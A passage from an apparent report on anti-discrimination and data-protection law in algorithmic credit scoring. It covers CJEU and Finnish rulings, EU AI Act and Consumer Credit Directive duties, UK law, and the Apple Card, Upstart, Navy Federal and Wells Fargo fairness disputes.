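The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet did not give her meaningful information about how it had reached the result. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

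The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the applicant who missed the cutoff by 10 points had lost 12 for a short credit history and 9 for high card balances. A useful explanation would show her that a longer history could have been enough to get the loan, but that lower card balances alone would not. The lender's AIR would not give her this information or help her discover that the credit file belonged to someone else.

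### The Finnish credit refusal

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused him. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company first told him it did not have to justify the decision, then said it had used a statistical scoring service. He had no payment defaults on record, and the company had not asked about his income.

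The service awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the applicant's sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The applicant would have got the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

On 21 March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, which Svea Ekonomi would have to pay only if it broke the ban. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal called the practice direct multiple discrimination. The company said it would appeal but never did.

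Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, go through the tribunal's reasoning. It accepted that lending is a business and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But it held that this means assessing the applicant's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets. The lender could not rely solely on a model of how other people behave. The tribunal then considered each variable:

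- **Sex:** EU law already prohibited its use as an actuarial factor in financial services.
- **First language:** Using it would in practice separate people along ethnic lines, without a compelling justification.
- **Place of residence:** The lender had not shown that general data about an area proved anything about one resident's ability to repay.
- **Age:** It might be relevant when assessing young people, but the lender had not justified its use here.

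Some group metrics would probably have missed the problem. If the points matched each group's actual rate of bad credit records, the score was calibrated. The lender could then have reported that its predictions were right on average for men and women, and for Finnish and Swedish speakers, even though it knew nothing about this man's ability to pay.

The tribunal's ruling most plausibly allows a lender to use a statistical model if the data describe the applicant's own finances. The tribunal named income, debts and employment as suitable variables, and it objected to decisions based *solely* on statistics about others. Taken literally, its objection to using other people's behaviour would rule out every credit score, because even a model that uses income learns from other borrowers how much income matters. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but the Finnish ombudsman who brought the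 case said that other lenders appeared to use similar scoring.

The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports a later, separate order under the GDPR, in which Finland's data protection ombudsman rejected Svea Ekonomi's fixed upper age limit because age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. He also ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decision to the person who had complained.

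### The AI Act's duties for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

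| Subject | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | Check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Bias | Look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent or reduce them | Assess the risks to fundamental rights before first using the system |
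| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the training and authority to do so |
| Applicants | Give deployers clear instructions and information about accuracy | Tell applicants that it uses the system and, in many cases, explain its role in a decision on request |

The Act does not name a fairness metric or set a limit for gaps between groups. An AIR could help show that a provider looked for bias, but a good ratio would not show that the training data were representative or that anyone at the lender could overrule the model. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, with lower maximums for small firms.

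These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

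The amendments also make it easier to test for bias with sensitive data. The GDPR generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this exception to deployers and to other AI systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and lenders can use it before the other duties begin. The processing must be strictly necessary, so a lender cannot use sensitive data if synthetic, anonymised or other data would work. The lender must also restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected.

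The GDPR does not list sex or age as sensitive data, so lenders can more easily test for disparities on those grounds. Article 4a allows a lender to process data on ethnicity, but the lender would still have to ask applicants for their ethnicity or estimate it, and estimates introduce errors.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use the GDPR's sensitive categories of data or information from social networks. Svea Ekonomi's score, which was not based on the applicant's finances, would clearly break the requirement to use financial information.

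Under the directive, a consumer can ask for human intervention if the assessment involves automated processing. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right applies even when a lender's staff make the final decision with the help of a score, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, say that it used automated processing and that they can ask for a human assessment.

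The directive also prohibits discrimination against people legally resident in the EU on the basis of nationality, place of residence or any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as age, disability, religion, language or sexual orientation. Lenders may still offer different terms if objective criteria justify them. For consumer credit, this partly fills the gap that the Commission's proposed 2008 directive was meant to close.

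### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by anyone who provides services to the public, including lenders. To prove indirect discrimination, a claimant must show that a practice puts people who share a protected characteristic, and the claimant personally, at a particular disadvantage. The lender can then defend the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

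In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to prove why a practice disadvantages their group, or that it disadvantages every member. The case was about a promotion exam that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The ruling matters for complex credit models, whose gaps between groups can be equally hard to explain.

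Sargeant and Magnusson report that British courts, like the CJEU, have resisted fixed statistical thresholds. They also cite a 2015 case in which a county court accepted a mortgage lender's interest in being repaid as a legitimate aim. The harder question will usually be whether the model is proportionate, including whether a less discriminatory alternative is available. Sargeant and Magnusson add that the alternative might be a process with no algorithm.

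They also propose their own metric, conditional estimation parity, which holds when the model's average error in estimating risk is the same for every protected group, among people with the same legitimate characteristics. Mistaken estimates would count against the lender, but not true differences in risk. The fintech platform that apparently overestimated women's risk would probably fail. However, nobody observes a person's true risk, so an auditor can only approximate the errors.

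Direct discrimination is generally a greater legal risk for a British lender than for an American one. British law does not require an intention to discriminate, and a good motive is no defence. It also treats a variable that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic as the characteristic itself, so using pregnancy counts as using sex. As in the United States, a lender that lowered its cutoff for only one group could face claims from refused applicants in the other, unless the policy fell within the Act's limited provisions for positive action. Financial firms may, however, use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source.

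British lenders can test for ethnic disparities more easily than most EU lenders because the Data Protection Act 2018 lets them process some sensitive data to monitor equality of treatment. The CJEU's SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings do not bind British courts because they came after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions but kept people's rights to be informed, to obtain human intervention and to contest a decision.

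The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, has not set a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups. In 2025 it said it had no plans for new rules on AI and would rely on existing ones, chiefly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the FCA's guidance on the Duty, a firm might not be acting in good faith if its algorithms embed or amplify bias and produce systematically worse outcomes for some groups, unless the firm can justify the difference objectively. The Duty also requires firms to monitor customer outcomes, so a lender needs to look at prices and the treatment of borrowers in difficulty as well as approval rates.

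## Public controversies over lending algorithms

A lender can spend years answering accusations of discrimination even if it has broken no law. The accusers seldom have the lender's data, so they rely on evidence such as one couple's credit limits, a website's offers to fictitious applicants, or public records of mortgage decisions. The lender usually responds with its own averages, which often don't address the specific complaint.

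### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's. According to Banking Dive, the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher than his. Other customers made similar complaints, and the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

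The regulator analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and reported in March 2021 that it had found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, by Find Know Do, describes the central finding as comparable results for women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics". This comparison is close to conditional statistical parity.

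The regulator also suggested that some couples were surprised because a person who uses a spouse's accounts only as an authorised user may wrongly believe that they have the same credit profile as the spouse. If women's credit histories are shorter because household accounts are in their husbands' names, the regulator's test will miss the effect on their credit limits because it holds credit history constant. Controlling for postcode hid the gap in the redlining example in the same way.

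The regulator imposed no penalty for discrimination, but it criticised Goldman's customer service and said a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust in the bank's decisions. During the investigation, the companies worked on explaining decisions better and helping rejected applicants improve their credit. They also changed a rule that made approved customers wait six months before appealing their terms. Evidence that men and women received equal limits on average would not have explained why Hansson's wife's limit was so low.

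Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024) reports that the CFPB accused Goldman and Apple of mishandling disputed Apple Card charges and misleading customers about interest-free payment plans. The $89 million stemmed from these accusations, not from the earlier discrimination complaints.

### Upstart and the price of a college

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused the online lending platform Upstart of charging people more because of where they had studied. According to KPBS (2020), the group had requested dozens of loan offers as a fictional 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000, changing only his college. In *New report finds educational redlining penalizes borrowers who attended community colleges* (2020), the group said that a graduate of Howard University, where 89% of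 students are black, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.

Upstart's co-founder Paul Gu replied in *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending* that one person had applied 26 times over two and a half months, during which his credit report had changed, and that the group had published only the three results that best suited its case. These are serious weaknesses in the test. Gu also said that, compared with a traditional model, Upstart's raised access to credit by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and gender group tested, and raised approvals of graduates from schools such as Howard by 46%.

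Such figures compare a new model with a traditional one, so they do not address the complaint about disparities between borrowers under the new model. If a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of black applicants, and a new model approves 50% and 25%, approvals rise by a quarter in both groups but the adverse impact ratio (AIR) stays at 0.5. Likewise, a Howard graduate could get a better offer from Upstart than from a bank and still pay more than an otherwise identical New York University graduate.

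Within days, five Democratic senators wrote to Upstart. A later review on Sen. Warren's office website objected to Upstart's use of the average test scores of a college's incoming students, because minority students are concentrated in colleges with lower averages. Massachusetts later made a similar objection to Earnest's use of college default rates.

Upstart stopped using the test scores and instead grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. For example, if graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average. The model therefore treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

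In December 2020 Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) and the Student Borrower Protection Center appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm tested the model only after these changes, so nobody outside Upstart knows how much they helped. It took no position on the original comparison between Howard and New York University in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

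The monitor treated an adverse impact ratio (AIR) below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022, and no other group the monitor tested fell below that level. The monitor found no individual variable likely to be a close proxy for race, sex or age, though it could not rule out combinations of variables. It said that the approval gap alone did not show a violation, and that it often finds such gaps in other lenders' models.

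Unlike the New York regulator, the monitor, Relman Colfax, did not hold credit characteristics constant. It argued in its second report that holding them constant can hide a gap that another model might reduce. The two inquiries therefore don't show that Goldman's model was fairer than Upstart's, because either company might have had a different result under the other's test.

### The dispute over a less discriminatory model

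The monitor then built alternatives to Upstart's model by removing variables and retuning the rest. Its third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), focuses on two of them. It compares their accuracy using an error measure whose details are confidential, with higher numbers meaning lower accuracy.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
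|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| AIR for black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of the lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor thought Model 2 was probably viable. It estimated that the existing model's average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way. It reasoned that Upstart could not reasonably reject an alternative whose error fell within a range the company already accepted. Upstart preferred to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference directly.

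The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the existing model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 in five tests, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher each time. The existing model's average error is 100, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 105 is within the monitor's range. But the alternative did worse in all five tests, so Upstart would call it less accurate.

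Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. The monitor was right that a real difference can be too small to matter, but the monitor's range is a poor measure of what matters, because it narrows as a lender runs more tests while the cost of a prediction error stays the same. With 15 tests instead of five, the monitor's estimate fell to about 5 points, and Model 2 only just qualified.

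The monitor had other evidence in favor of Model 2, which predicted default as well as the existing model did and was weaker only when the measure also included early repayment, which reduces the interest investors receive. In a separate experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor interpreted this result with caution because it had used some of the later data to decide which variables to remove.

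The profit estimates are also uncertain because they assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, and the monitor's analysis suggested that the model overestimated defaults. The loss would have fallen mainly on the banks and investors that fund the loans, while Upstart would have collected more fees. Upstart argued that those investors are highly sensitive to accuracy, so their losses could eventually lead to losses for Upstart.

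Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never asked it to adopt Model 2, and the two sides never agreed on a standard for future models. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. The monitor warned that if a lender accepts only alternatives exactly as accurate as its current model, even elaborate testing may become "window-dressing".

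Both sides could cite the outcome in their favour. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart announce final monitorship report on AI* (2024), an Upstart executive said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". The monitor did find higher rates for black, Hispanic and female applicants, but the differences were below its threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. Upstart paid no fine, but it gave outsiders access to its data and model for more than three years, and an approval gap for black applicants is now on the public record.

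### Navy Federal and public mortgage data

Outsiders can examine mortgage decisions directly because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to publish them. A journalist can download the records, select one type of loan, and calculate each group's approval rate by dividing its approvals by its approvals and refusals combined. A regression can also control for income, debt relative to income, and property value, which the records include. The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) notes that the public records omit applicants' credit scores, although lenders have to report them to the government.

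In December 2023 CNN used these records to examine Navy Federal, the largest US credit union, which lends to members of the military and veterans. Tolan, Ash and Marsh, in *The nation's largest credit union rejected more than half its Black conventional mortgage applicants*, reported that it had the widest gap between white and black approval rates of any major lender. For conventional home purchase loans in 2022, Banking Dive reported approval rates of 77.1% for white applicants, 48.5% for black applicants and 55.8% for Latino applicants. These rates give an AIR of 0.63 for black applicants and 0.72 for Latino applicants. The gap remained after CNN controlled for more than a dozen variables in the public data, according to ABC 17 News' *Navy Federal says external review finds 'non-race factors' explained mortgage approval disparities*.

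Navy Federal and three credit union trade groups objected that CNN had ignored important credit criteria. The objection is reasonable because average credit scores differ between racial groups. But credit scores affect every lender's figures, so they do not by themselves explain why Navy Federal's gap was the widest. The credit union may have attracted black applicants with weaker credit than other lenders did, or it may have treated similar applicants differently. The public data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

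The lender then hired Debo Adegbile, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, to review its decisions. *Non-HMDA Factors Refute Discrimination Allegations at Navy Federal* (Ivey, 2024) quotes him as saying that the gap falls below 1% "when all relevant factors are controlled for". This is evidence against unequal treatment of people with similar records, but much weaker evidence against disparate impact, because the factors themselves may be unjustified. Outsiders without the credit scores cannot repeat the calculation.

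The trade groups also used a different metric. NAFCU's *Credit Union Groups Call Out CNN's Misleading Report* cites the share of credit unions' mortgage lending that goes to black borrowers, and Navy Federal Credit Union's *Application for first extension of time to file cert petition* (2026) calls the credit union the country's leading lender to black borrowers. A leading lender to black borrowers can still be unusually likely to reject black applicants. If 1,000 white and 1,000 black people applied and were approved at the rates CNN reported, 39% of the borrowers would be black, a far higher share than at most lenders, but the AIR would still be 0.63.

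Whether Navy Federal looks unusual also depends on which lenders it is compared with. CU Times (2024), a trade paper, found that in 2023 minority applicants were twice as likely as white applicants to be refused at Navy Federal, and that the same was true at other large credit unions.

### From a ratio to a lawsuit

Applicants sued Navy Federal within days of CNN's report. Members of the Congressional Black Caucus met its departing chief executive in February 2024. They cited CNN's figures in a letter, published by Rep. Cleaver's office, to its federal regulators. Ten Democratic senators had also written about the gap.

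In May 2024 a federal judge let nine applicants pursue disparate impact claims against Navy Federal individually but not on behalf of a class. She thought the circumstances of each application were too individual for a class action, according to *Virginia Federal Court Rejects Class Claims In Navy Discrimination Suit* (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2024). In February 2026 an appeals court partly reversed her by two votes to one. It held that she had been too early to rule out a class seeking an order to change the lender's practices, according to *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal's mortgage lending practices* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). She had ruled before either side could obtain evidence from the other (Maatman, Bjork and Sheridan, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Splits The Baby In Deciding That Virginia District Court Erred*). In April 2026 Navy Federal was preparing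 to ask the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. The case was then in its third year, and no court had found that the lender discriminated.

In a similar case against Wells Fargo, the plaintiffs' claim went beyond the simple ratio. A Bloomberg analysis in 2022 found that the bank had approved 47% of black homeowners who applied to refinance a mortgage in 2020, and 72% of white ones, according to Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision*. That is an AIR of 0.65, and two senators soon demanded an explanation. The plaintiffs later sought to represent at least 119,100 people whom Wells Fargo had refused. HousingWire's *Mortgage underwriting algorithm at heart of Wells Fargo's racial disparity lawsuit* reports that all of them had first received approval from the bank's own scoring system or those of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which buy many US mortgages.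 These earlier approvals partly answer the objection that the ratio ignores credit risk, and they direct attention to what happened between the automated approval and the refusal.

### How much testing helped the lenders

Goldman benefited most from having records that an outsider could check, since without them it could have offered only assurances. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) says the regulator noted the bank's fair lending programme and called the bank's decisions "explainable, lawful, and consistent with the Bank's credit policy". Heinemeier Hansson's comparison had suggested discrimination against women in general, but complete data on hundreds of thousands of people did not support that.

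The source of the evidence mattered as much as its content. A regulator cleared Goldman, and Upstart's critics helped choose its monitor, but Navy Federal's most favourable figure came from a lawyer it had hired. Even good evidence was slow to arrive. New York published its report 16 months after the first tweets, and Upstart's monitor finished four years after the original accusation.

The documented consequences in these cases are mainly investigations, hostile letters from Congress, litigation and product changes. The number of customers the lenders lost is unknown, so the damage to their reputations may have been larger or smaller than the publicity suggests.
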